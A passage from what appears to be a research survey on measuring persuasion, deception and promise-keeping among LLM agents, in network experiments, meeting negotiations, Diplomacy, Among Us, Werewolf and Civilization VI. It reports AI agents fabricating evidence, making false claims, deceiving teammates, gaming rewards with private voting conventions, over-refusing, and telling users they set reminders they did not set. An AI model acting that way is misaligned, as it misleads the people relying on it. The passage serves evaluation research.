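If a listener gives the fourth answer a probability of 40% and the fifth 60%, its score is 0.60. If the probabilities change to 10% and 90%, the score rises to 0.65, although the fifth answer is still the most likely. The probe can therefore detect a change that would be missed by a question that recorded only the most likely answer. The software also logged each agent's actions and every post the agent saw, including who wrote the post and how it reached the agent.

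With GPT-4o and one persuader, 53.4% of listeners ended up in favour of the statement after moving at least 0.10 towards it. But listeners said they had reversed their opinion in only 0.18% of their messages, and that their opinion had hardened in 0.11%. The researchers conclude that reading the text alone would miss important shifts.

This is probably right, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The first is a share of agents and the others are shares of messages, so an agent that wrote ten messages and announced its change once would have announced it in only 10% of them. Some listeners were also in favour from the start and had no reversal to announce. Another 12.4% of messages softened an earlier position, so softening was not rare.

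The persuaders' private plans did not reliably match the messages they posted. Only 72.7% of the persuasion techniques in the plans also appeared in the messages. A language model identified the techniques, and people judged 87.3% of its labels correct, so labelling errors may account for part of the gap.

The exposure records help show who influenced whom. When two persuaders competed, each post that a listener saw directly from one of them was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side in all four models. The shift per post was 0.0025 to 0.0055 for the persuader in favour and 0.0037 to 0.0069 for the one against. The researchers estimate that these shifts add up to between 0.16 and 0.32 over a whole run, with about 50 posts from each side. Posts that reached a listener through a third agent were usually associated with smaller shifts.

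With only one persuader, most listeners moved towards the persuader's view in four of the five networks, but the number of posts a listener saw hardly predicted its next change of belief. It is unclear what moved them. The researchers treat the exposure results as associations, not proof of cause, with good reason. An agent's position in the network determined both its starting opinion and what it saw. Its prompt also described its current opinion, based on the latest score, so one score could affect the next.

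All 4,400 runs included at least one persuader, so they don't show how much the listeners' opinions would drift without one. This matters most for the runs with competing persuaders, because average opinions there ended close to the model's opinion of the statement with no social network. Some of the movement may have been a return to that default.

### Does a changed opinion affect later work?

The agents in the social network had no other task, so the experiment could not show whether a new belief changes what an agent does elsewhere. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, tested this by trying to change an agent's opinion and then giving it unrelated work. Each run had five steps:

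1. The agent chose between two opposing claims, for example on whether universities should keep tenure for professors.
2. It read one persuasive sentence for the other side, a neutral message of similar length, or nothing.
3. If it had read a message, it said whether it agreed with the target claim, restated the claim in its own words and gave a consideration it would apply in future.
4. It chose between the claims again.
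5. It wrote a computer program or researched an unrelated topic on the web.

The models were small (GPT-4.1-nano, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama-3.1-8B), and newer or larger ones may behave differently.

Stated opinions were unstable. In a separate test, the agents answered eight unrelated questions before the final check on their opinion. Even without a persuasion tactic, Llama changed its stance and kept the new one in 86.7% of runs. With a tactic, it did so in 65.8% to 80.6% of runs, depending on the tactic. An evaluator who tested only the persuasive messages would have credited them with changes that were more common when no tactic was used. For GPT-4.1-nano, persuasion raised the rate from 51.5% to between 63.3% and 69.4%.

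The web research results for GPT-4.1-nano, from a revised version of the paper, were as follows:

| What came before the task | Runs | Time | Searches | Pages visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added message | 150 | 83.1 s | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Neutral message | 150 | 61.5 s | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Persuasive message, opinion changed | 491 | 94.8 s | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Persuasive message, opinion unchanged | 259 | 97.9 s | 3.0 | 5.2 |

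Agents that read a persuasive message spent 56% longer on their research than agents that read a neutral one. Nearly two thirds of this gap came from the neutral message, which shortened the research by 26% compared with no message. The persuasive message lengthened it by 15% compared with no message.

Agents whose opinion changed worked much like agents whose opinion did not. In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Jeong and colleagues compared the two groups on several measures of coding and web research, and none of the 15 overall differences was statistically significant. The persuasive message, or the conversation around it, may have affected the agents' research, but the new opinion does not seem to be the cause.

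These comparisons could still miss an effect, because the agents were not randomly assigned to be persuaded, and agents that change their minds easily may also search differently. Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem by telling some agents, just before the task, that they believed a claim. These agents made 26.9% fewer searches and visited 16.9% fewer pages than agents told to stay neutral. Agents told that they disbelieved the claim behaved much like the neutral ones.

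This is better evidence that context can affect unrelated work, but it is not evidence about persuasion. Nobody had convinced the agents of anything, and they were instructed to let the belief influence "how you frame issues, evaluate tradeoffs, and judge what is reasonable". The disbelief prompt contained almost the same instruction, so the instruction alone does not explain the difference.

Jeong and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini grade the finished reports from 1 to 5. Compared with reports written after no message, the overall grade was 0.20 lower for persuaded agents and 0.10 lower for unpersuaded ones. The difference between the two groups is the best sign that the change of opinion itself mattered, but it is small and was published without a margin of error. GPT-5-mini saw only the task and the report, so it could not check the report against the web pages.

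### Winning a slot and losing the meeting

Persuasion can also change a choice without benefiting the team. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) had two agents schedule a meeting for their users. Agent A scored 1 for its preferred slot, 0.5 for another acceptable slot, and 0 for an undesirable slot or no meeting. The researchers instructed A to negotiate fairly in the baseline and to win its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion in other runs.

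Smith and colleagues define persuasion more narrowly than usual, as influence through arguments and framing without lies or threats. But in the study's other tasks, where one agent had to approve another's flawed proposal, 57% of persuasion transcripts contained a false claim, despite instructions not to make one.

The scheduling task had 18 pairings of models, with about 100 runs per condition for each pairing. The results were:

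| A's instructions | Preferred slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

In the baseline, A got its preferred slot only 2.7% of the time. Persuasion made that outcome much more common, but its average effect on A's score was close to zero. Compared with getting an acceptable slot, getting the preferred one adds half a point and losing the meeting subtracts half a point. If most baseline negotiations ended with an acceptable slot, gains in about 34% of runs and losses in about 35% would almost cancel out.

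The negotiations broke down most often because A turned down a compromise offered by Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the other agent. Persuasion lowered A's score in five of the six pairings where the other agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and raised it in seven of the twelve where it was Gemma-4-31b-it or GPT-5.4-mini. An agent that argues well can still do badly if it doesn't know when to accept an offer. Both users lose here if there is no meeting, whereas a player in Diplomacy or a hidden-role game may gain from a rival's loss.

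Deception raised A's score by almost 0.3, because it won the preferred slot more often and ended fewer negotiations. This doesn't make it good for the team. The score covers only A's user, and a slot that suits A may be costly for B. Apart from the runs with no deal, the results cannot show whether the two users together were better or worse off. To measure the joint result, an evaluator would need to score both calendars. (The coercion runs had a limit of 8 turns instead of 12, which may have increased their share of failed negotiations.)

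### Longer messages and longer conversations

A language model may follow a message partly because it is long. Suppose two advisers name different doors and B follows the longer message 80% of the time, whatever it contains. If the evaluator's chosen persuader always writes more, it will seem to win over 80% of listeners by argument. If each adviser writes the longer message in half the runs, regardless of who is right, B will pick the safe door only 50% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

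A long message can shift stated opinions, probed beliefs and choices, so all three can show this false success. Measures of causal influence have the same weakness if one imposed message is a paragraph and the other is a single word. The joint result is a safer measure, but it reveals the bias toward length only if the longer messages are often wrong or unhelpful.

Jeong and colleagues reduced the problem by matching the length of their neutral and persuasive messages and limiting the persuasive ones to 28 words. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* counts posts rather than words. It reports that the persuader arguing against the statement had a larger association per post with every model, and suggests that negative arguments may have more influence. The same pattern could appear if that persuader wrote longer posts.

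Longer conversations cause a similar problem. In Smith and colleagues' approval tasks, a persuading agent could keep arguing after a rejection, for up to four messages, while a baseline run ended at the first decision. They acknowledge that their estimates include the effect of these extra chances. If a reviewer had a 10% chance of approving a proposal at each request, regardless of the arguments, it would approve 10% of proposals after one request and 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, after up to four.

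None of the three experiments was designed to isolate the effect of length. An evaluator could do so by writing short and long versions of two messages, one with a relevant fact and one without, and giving the baseline the same number of turns. If listeners follow the long messages equally often with and without the fact, they are responding to something other than the evidence.

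## Diplomacy and hidden-role games

In some competitive games, players talk before they move, software records every message and move for the evaluator, and fixed rules determine the result. Players also have reasons to lie to one another, unlike agents with a shared reward. But win rate, the usual score, depends on many things besides communication.

### A promised support in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players lead European powers just before the First World War. They compete for 34 provinces called supply centres, and a player who controls a majority of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, but their agreements are not binding. They then write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at once.

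All units are equally strong, so one unit can't drive out another on its own. It needs *support* from a second unit, which stays where it is and adds its strength to the attack. The second unit can belong to another player. A support order has to name the exact move it supports, so it works only if the two players' orders match.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) gives an example in which England offers to help a German fleet move from the Skagerrak, a sea area, into Sweden. The table shows what would happen if a Russian fleet were defending Sweden and no other unit interfered.

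| English fleet in Norway | German fleet in the Skagerrak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the move to Sweden | Moves to Sweden | Two units beat one, and Germany takes Sweden. |
| Withholds its support | Moves to Sweden | One unit faces one, and the attack fails. |
| Supports the move to Sweden | Attacks Norway | The support has no effect, and Germany's attack on Norway also fails. |

The players could exchange exactly the same messages in all three cases. Only the orders show whether either of them broke the agreement.

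### How Cicero won

Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy program, combines a strategy system that picks moves with a language model that writes messages to fit them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that these results did not show whether Cicero succeeded because of its language or its strategy.

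Researchers ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which people took 69 of the seats and copies of Cicero took the other 99. They used 8,878 pieces of text from earlier games, annotated by people, to train a parser that turns a message into the orders it mentions. For each player, they then compared the orders planned before any talks, the orders mentioned in messages, and the final orders.

- A *broken commitment* occurs when a player promises an order that is not among its final orders.
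- *Persuasion* occurs when a player's final orders include one that another player suggested and that was not in the original plan.

If Germany planned to enter the North Sea but moves to Sweden at England's suggestion, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, it has broken a commitment. The results were:

| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that persuaded | Messages with a broken commitment |
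|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, although it was about half as good as people at persuading people. Copies of Cicero held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. The chance of winning 20 or more would then have been about 1%, so Cicero probably was the stronger player. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with each of the seven powers.

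The persuasion figures are more reliable than those for broken commitments. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the persuasion cases the software flagged were correct, compared with 51% of the broken commitments it flagged. Even a correctly flagged case of persuasion doesn't prove that the message caused the change, since the player might have thought of the better move anyway.

Cicero's arguments may not be the only reason people resisted it, because some players may have rejected good suggestions that came from a bot. They knew that some of their opponents were bots, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which ones. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people, even though the software found fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by people.

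The best evidence that Cicero relies on strategy comes from 180 further games among seven copies of it. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three sent normal messages in 60 games, only messages about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old games in the other 60. The better of the first two message types added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

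Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins mainly through strategy. The evidence for this is strong in games among copies of Cicero, but weaker in games with people. The copies rarely follow one another's suggestions, so making their messages meaningless has little effect on how they play. People might respond more to messages. Muting some of the copies in games with human players would test this directly.

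### Negotiation tactics and better positions

In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) sorted players' messages by eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologising, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. They used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label a large collection of games between people, after comparing several models' labels with their own on 128 messages to choose one.

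All eight tactics correlated positively with the number of supply centres a player gained that year. The correlation was strongest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20), and weakest for personal thoughts (0.13). Models that used the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centres were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a simple baseline.

These correlations can't show that the tactics worked. A player who is about to capture a province has a concrete move to discuss and may find more players willing to talk. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues matched winners and losers by how many centres they held, and winners still used more of the tactics. This makes it less likely that holding more centres explains the whole difference, but two players with the same number of centres can have very different prospects.

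The study also gave language models situations from the human games and compared their messages with the ones people had written. The models used a different mix of tactics, and further training on human messages brought them closer to the human mix. This comparison measures style, so a model could learn to build rapport as often as people do without getting any more support orders.

### Claims that a game log can check

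In Among Us, most players are *crewmates*, who move around a map completing tasks. The rest are *impostors*, who secretly try to kill them. When someone reports a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor, and impostors win when there are at least as many of them as surviving crewmates. If a player claims to have been in the medical bay, software can check the claim against the log of everyone's locations.

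In *Among Them*, Idziejczak and colleagues (2025) ran 640 games of a text version with eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Each game had four crewmates and one impostor. Another model, Gemini Flash 1.5, tagged the conversations for 25 persuasion techniques, such as appealing to logic or demanding that others prove their innocence. The players used 22 of the techniques without being prompted to.

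Players that used more persuasive phrases won less often (correlation −0.24), and those that produced more text also won slightly less often (−0.07). These correlations do not show that persuasion reduces a player's chance of winning. The first is based on the number of phrases per player, so a player that is already in trouble and has to defend itself in meeting after meeting will have a high count. Both correlations also combine impostors and crewmates. Impostors won only 39.4% of games, so if they used more persuasive phrases than crewmates did, a negative correlation would appear even if the phrases had no effect.

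In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games in which every player was a copy of Llama 3.2. Most setups had four to eight players, divided into crewmates and impostors. The number of ejections predicted whether the crewmates won, but the number of meetings and the length of the messages hardly did. They conclude that talk helps when it leads to collective action. This is plausible, but ejections predict wins partly because the rules give crewmates the win when they eject the last impostor.

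They also used Gemini to classify deceptive messages. It labelled 91.2% as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language, and 2.2% as false statements. No type of deception reliably predicted who won. Vagueness is weak evidence of deception, though, since an honest crewmate who saw nothing also has little definite to say.

Another of their findings, that 98% of all messages were requests or suggestions, is doubtful. Gemini labelled the messages three times and gave the same label each time in only 40.9% of cases. If 98% had been requests or suggestions in every run, at least 94% of the messages would have received the same label each time. The deception labels were more stable, with 87.2% identical across three runs.

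### Training speech by its effect on listeners

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained crewmates to speak by measuring how each message changed the other players' beliefs. Before the discussion and after every message, the software asked each crewmate whom it would vote for. The training added up the probabilities that the living crewmates gave to the true impostor:

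B = Σₖ P(crewmate *k* votes for the true impostor).

The speaker's reward was the change in B, the sum of the crewmates' probabilities of voting for the true impostor, from before the message to after it. Suppose three crewmates would vote for the impostor with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.9. One of them says that Green was leaving the room where the body lay, and the probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The total rises to 1.3, so the speaker receives a reward of 0.4. The crewmates also learned to listen, through a separate reward for identifying the impostor from what they had seen and heard.

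The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters. Teams trained in both listening and speaking won about twice as often as teams that learned only from the game's own rewards. Most of this improvement came from learning to listen, and adding the reward for speaking raised the win rate only a little. Sarkar and colleagues note that agents already shared their suspicions without a speaking reward. The doubled win rate is therefore better evidence that the crewmates learned to interpret the discussion than that they learned to persuade.

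The speaking reward also led the trained crewmates to often make up evidence against the real impostor, because it rewarded messages that moved listeners towards the right answer even if they were false. Chen and colleagues' training avoided this by rewarding only true, well-founded reports.

In early training runs, some teams found ways to win without discussion. In some runs, all the crewmates stayed silent and voted out the impostor when it spoke. In others, the crewmates waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These habits produced nearly perfect win rates, but they would fail against an impostor that knew about them or with a crewmate that didn't share them. Preventing one crewmate from learning fixed the problem, because the others could not rely on a private convention.

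### Acts that deceive without words

An impostor can mislead crewmates by pretending to do a task or by walking away from a body without reporting it. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of Among Us in Minecraft to study such acts. Each match had six crewmates and two impostors, all controlled by models that process both images and text. A language-model judge looked for 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, 11 of them non-verbal.

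In 192 matches with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, impostor wins correlated most strongly with killing when no witness was near (0.43) and fleeing after a kill (0.41). Among verbal behaviours, turning another player's words against that player had the strongest correlation (0.21), and inventing an alibi had almost none (−0.02). Ahn and colleagues conclude that non-verbal deception contributes more to winning than verbal deception.

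The rules bias this comparison against speech. If both impostors survive, four of the six crewmates must die or be ejected before the impostors can win by numbers. Matches that impostors win will therefore usually contain more kills, and each kill gives the judge another chance to count a careful killing or an escape. The researchers acknowledge that some of these behaviours may simply be good play. Comparing impostors with the same number of kills would show more clearly whether hiding a kill helps.

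Speech could also have directly decided only a few of the crewmates' wins. Of the 105 wins, 98 came from completing tasks and seven from voting out the impostors. Votes may still have contributed to some of the 98 task wins, for example by removing one of the two impostors before it could kill again.

A second experiment compared 12 models over 1,152 matches. As impostors, Gemini-3-flash won most often (70.8%), while Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B won least often (36.5% each). Ahn and colleagues describe two routes to success, with the Gemini-3 models relying on pretending to do tasks and Kimi-K2.5 on false statements. The evidence for the second route is thin, because false statements made up about the same share of deceptive acts for Kimi-K2.5 (43.2%), which won 66.7% of its matches as impostor, as for Qwen3.5-9B (43.5%). The share of false statements therefore can't explain the difference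 in win rates, although their quality might.

The software around the models mattered about as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, changing how the crewmates remembered and planned reduced the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%, a drop about as large as the gap between the best and worst of the 12 models. The main experiments gave agents a map with other players' last known positions. When impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten matches, so the main results describe deception by agents that had considerable help finding their way.

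### Votes and beliefs in Werewolf

Werewolf has no tasks to complete, so the game depends more on discussion. A few players are werewolves, who know one another and kill a player each night. By day, everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. Some villagers have special powers. For example, the seer can check each night whether one player is a werewolf, and the witch can save a victim or poison a player.

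Survival is a poor measure of skill in Werewolf, because a werewolf can last a long time by doing little more than repeating what the villagers say. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang et al., 2025) scores individual decisions instead. It gives models the public information available at decisive moments in more than 80 televised games. The models then choose the best strategy or statement from nine options, cast a vote, and name the players they think are on the other side. It scores the first two tasks against the choices of the winning side's best player, and the third against the players' true roles.

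| Model | Choosing what to say or do | Matching the vote | Identifying opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

DeepSeek-R1 was better than GPT-5 at matching the expert's votes but much worse at working out who the opponents were. A single score would hide this difference. Scoring votes separately from beliefs also makes sense because a werewolf may deliberately vote for someone it knows to be innocent.

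Gemini-2.5-Pro's lead in the first column deserves some caution, because the same model helped write the questions and the wrong answers. The scoring also assumes that the winning side's best player chose well, although a good player can make a poor choice and still win. Nor is choosing from nine options the same as composing a speech that changes votes. (Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano's 0.317 as close to random, but random guessing would score about 0.11.)

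In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared agents' actions with a running estimate of who the werewolves were. Their software updated each player's estimate after every claim, vote and death, using only what that player could see. The agents received these estimates in 200 games and played another 200 without them, using the same random seeds. All agents used the model deepseek-chat.

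The villagers' side won 39.0% of games with the estimates and 20.5% without them. The witch also poisoned someone on its own side less often, in 4 of 11 attempts with the estimates compared with 22 of 29 without them. The win rate alone would not show this improvement, which is based on a small number of poisonings.

It is unclear how the estimates helped. When the software recommended a target, agents chose the top suspect only about 21% of the time. This figure includes werewolves, who have good reason to ignore a recommendation to attack a teammate. When only the villagers received estimates, they followed them 37% of the time. But those villagers won just 25.3% of games, while villagers won 31.3% when only the werewolves received estimates. If the estimates helped mainly by improving villagers' deductions, villagers should have won more often when they were the side receiving them. Gao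 and colleagues therefore leave the cause open.

### What else decides a game

Some roles are easier to win with than others. Crewmates won 60.6% of the games in *Among Them*, while impostors won most of the games in Milkowski and Weninger's experiment. If crewmates win 60% of games and impostors win 40%, whatever model plays them, a model that plays as a crewmate in 80% of its games will win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of them, and one that does so in only 20% will win 44%. The second model would look worse even if both were equally good.

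Swapping roles solves this problem. In Among Them, each pair of different models played ten games in each arrangement of roles. Separate results for each role are also useful. GPT-4o, for example, finished last overall mainly because it did badly as a crewmate. In Diplomacy, a fair test has to rotate players through all seven powers. In the games with Cicero, people played France 14 times but England only five.

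An impostor can look persuasive because its opponents are weak or inattentive. In 31 of the Among Them games, an impostor gave itself away by saying that it was the impostor or had faked a task, but crewmates directly noticed in only eight of those games. Testing every model against the same fixed opponents makes the scores comparable, but a model may learn to exploit those opponents' weaknesses. Sarkar and colleagues addressed this by training new impostors against their crewmates over several rounds. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, which is better evidence of their skill than a high score against one impostor would be.

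Luck can distort a comparison even when the number of games seems large. An evaluator would need nearly 1,600 independent games with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true win rates of 50% and 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Gao and colleagues reduced the effect of luck by using shared seeds, which gave both versions of the agents the same starting conditions. They then counted the pairs of games with different winners. The villagers' side won only the game with the estimates in 58 pairs and only the game without them in 21, a split that would be very unlikely if the estimates made no difference.

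A team can also win because of a rule unrelated to persuasion. When time runs out, the crewmates win in Among Them, but the impostors win in Ahn and colleagues' Minecraft game. As an impostor in Among Them, GPT-4o pretended to do tasks in 76% of its rounds and often lost when time ran out. The same caution would have won those games under the Minecraft game's rule, and one team of impostors there did win on time without killing anybody. Evaluators should therefore report separately how many games ended through votes, completed tasks, kills and time limits.

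Muting players provides a baseline without communication. In a hidden-role game, though, muting only one player could make it look suspicious, just as speaking made a player look suspicious when the crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' work were silent. It would be safer to mute everyone, or to replace messages with unrelated ones from other games, as Wongkamjan and colleagues did in Diplomacy.

Scoring each vote or order gives more detail than comparing win rates. Suppose four crewmates and an impostor are left, and only one crewmate would vote for the impostor. After a speech whose claims match the game log, three would. One of those three then abstains, while the fourth crewmate and the impostor vote for the same innocent player, so the vote ties at two each and nobody is ejected. If the crewmates go on to lose, the win rate reflects only the defeat. Scoring the individual votes shows that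 a true speech changed two crewmates' minds and that one crewmate then failed to act on its belief. Because votes within a game influence one another, the margin of error should be based on the number of games, not the number of votes.

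## Whether agents do what they said they would do

A crewmate that suspects the right player but abstains has failed to act on its belief, but it has broken a promise only if it told the others how it would vote. To measure message-action consistency, an evaluator therefore needs to record both what each agent said it would do and what it did.

### Tracking a commitment

The test has four steps:

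1. Extract the commitment. "I'll push the left door" is one, but "I could push the left door" is not. Whoever does the extracting shouldn't see what happened next, because a promise can look vaguer once its author has broken it.
2. Fix its deadline and conditions. "If the light turns green, I'll push" comes due only if the light turns green. For promises without a deadline, the evaluator should choose a default before looking at the results.
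3. Match it to the logged actions.
4. Score it as kept (1), partly kept (0.5) or broken (0).

Suppose an agent makes ten promises, and the conditions for two of them never arise. Of the other eight, it keeps four, partly keeps two and breaks two. Its score is (4 + 2 × 0.5)/8, or 62.5%. Counting the two that never came due as broken would lower the score to 50%.

An agent can also keep every promise by making only easy ones, so evaluators should report the number of promises and the team's result alongside the rate of kept promises. The same steps work for a promised support order in Diplomacy, a promised share of the wood in the resource-allocation game, or a coding agent's promise to leave a file alone.

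### Four causes in one log

The score doesn't explain why an agent broke a promise. In this invented log, A and B are searching a building and must push a heavy door together:

| Step | Log |
|---|---|
| 12 | B tells A, "I'll push the left door with you at step 20." |
| 13 | A agrees and walks to the left door. |
| 14–19 | B walks to the storeroom. |
| 20 | A pushes the left door. B opens a cupboard. The door stays shut. |

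Four causes could produce these entries. An evaluator may be able to tell them apart from the rest of the log, and could test each explanation with a rerun that changes one thing.

| Cause | What else the log would contain | What to change in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| B could not do it. | B's harness has no command for pushing doors. | Add the command. |
| B lost track of it. | B's prompt holds only its last five steps, so the promise has dropped out by step 20. | Put the promise back in the prompt. |
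| B had good reason to change plan. | At step 19, B learns that the left door has an alarm. It sends a warning, which reaches A at step 21. | Remove the alarm. |
| B never meant it. | At step 12, B's private reasoning reads, "This will keep A busy while I search the cupboard." | Reward B only for opening the door. |

The first cause is the easiest to establish, because the list of B's commands is enough. The second is harder to establish, because an agent that never mentions its promise may still remember it. The same difficulty arose with the abandoned agreements in the resource-allocation game.

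An agent can have a good reason to change its plan and still fail to coordinate. If B had learned about the alarm at step 14 and said nothing, it would have been right to change its plan, but leaving A at the door would still have been a coordination failure.

### Plans in a long strategy game

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of this test to Civilization VI, a strategy game that can last over 300 turns. A single agent plays against the game's built-in opponents and learns only what it asks for through software commands. At the end of each turn, it writes a diary entry with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns.

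Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted commitments from selected diary entries, each with a target such as a city or a unit. It then labelled each one as executed, partly executed or not executed within the next ten turns. If *Y* is the number executed, *P* the number partly executed and *N* the total, the score is

(*Y* + 0.5*P*) / *N*.

Andrews and colleagues call this score the "reflection-action gap", although a higher value means better follow-through. The games took place in April 2026, with these results:

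| Time allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 turns | 33.6% | 50.0% | 44.1% | 40.8% |
| 10 turns | 48.2% | 65.8% | 63.2% | 57.7% |
| 20 turns | 57.3% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 63.4% |

Partly executed plans earn half credit, so these percentages are not the share of plans that the agents carried out. An agent that half-finishes every plan scores 50%, as does one that finishes half its plans and ignores the rest. Extra time helped, but after 20 turns the agents had still fully executed about 54% of their commitments, partly executed 18% and not executed 28%.

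The sample is too small to rank the models. It has 142 commitments from 27 diary entries, which Andrews and colleagues did not choose at random. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 55 commitments for Claude, 68 for GPT-5.4 and 19 for Gemini, so one more kept commitment would raise Gemini's score by about five points. Another seven entries, six from GPT-5.4, were excluded because the labeller's output was unusable.

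One of the researchers independently labelled 100 of the commitments and agreed with Haiku on 92 (kappa 0.87). This supports the labels, but the check doesn't cover commitments that Haiku failed to extract. Haiku also belongs to the same model family as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three contestants. Claude scored lowest, so there is no sign of favouritism, although a fairer labeller might have scored it lower still.

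The score treats all four causes alike. Three of the unexecuted commitments were "Found second city", "Build campuses in new cities" and "Check victory progress". A rival might have taken the site for the second city, which would be a good reason to change the plan. The campuses depended on having new cities. Checking victory progress takes one command, so the agent could probably have done it.

Losing track is more plausible, because the agents also made this check less often than their instructions recommended, every 30 to 75 turns instead of every 20. In 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent never checked during those turns. An agent might also have decided the check wasn't worth the time.

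These were one agent's plans for itself, and no partner relied on them. An agent might treat its diary as a list of ideas but take more care with a promise to a teammate. It might also do worse with a teammate, because a joint action has to happen at the agreed time and not just within ten turns.

### Promises an agent has no means of keeping

An evaluator can sometimes tell as soon as an agent makes a promise that the agent will break it. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. The agent may lack the ability, as when it promises to send an email but has no email tool. It may not be running when the promise comes due. Or it may promise that someone else will act, without any way to arrange it.

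They also count two related failures. In a *false claim*, the agent says it has set a reminder when it has not. In an *unanchored promise*, the agent has a reminder tool but doesn't use it.

Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 293 requests to do something later, with the models' thinking modes off. They varied which tools the models had. One set-up had none, one had basic tools such as a clock, and three others added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. In the baseline, they did not tell the agent in the prompt whether it could act later.

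Without tools, 45.9% of replies failed, with 37.2% making empty promises and 8.7% making false claims. The failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. With a scheduler, the average failure rate fell to 14.8%.

These rates depend on the mix of requests. About half came from templates the researchers wrote, partly because such requests are rare in public chat logs. When the model had no tools, including in runs where it played a customer-support agent, 51.7% of replies to the templates failed, compared with 26.2% of replies to requests taken from a collection of voice-assistant commands. The headline rate may therefore be higher than the failure rate in ordinary use.

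GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4% of the time without tools. It ran at its lowest reasoning effort and judged its own replies.

Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies with the four smaller models. They added a few facts about what the agent could do after replying, added instructions to use the right tool or decline, or had the model rewrite any reply that an automatic checker flagged. The table shows the changes in percentage points. *Over-refusal* means declining a request the agent could have fulfilled.

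| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Over-refusal, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Give instructions | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Stating the facts helped when the agent had no way to act later, but not when it had a scheduler. Rewriting the reply worked better, but it only makes the reply honest and doesn't set the reminder. A teammate that hears "I can't" could make another plan, but someone would still have to do the job.

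The checker uses GPT-6.1 Sol to find promises, fixed rules to compare them with the available tools, and the same model again to judge the rest of the reply. Measured against human labels, it caught 92% of failures (its recall), but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures (its precision). It typically mistook an honest refusal or a question for an empty promise. Tang and colleagues calculate that the failure rate without tools would still be at least 31.5% after removing these false alarms.

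They also argue that the false alarms don't affect comparisons between the remedies, because the same checker scored them all. This is doubtful for rewriting, since the checker both chose the replies to rewrite and scored the results. If it wrongly flags an honest reply and then accepts a reworded version, the measured failure rate falls even though the original reply was honest. People could label a sample of rewritten replies to show how much of the improvement is real.

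### Knowing something and not acting on it

Putting a forgotten promise back in the prompt gives the agent the information but does not guarantee that the agent will use it. Two studies have examined whether models act on information they have, although neither tested promises.

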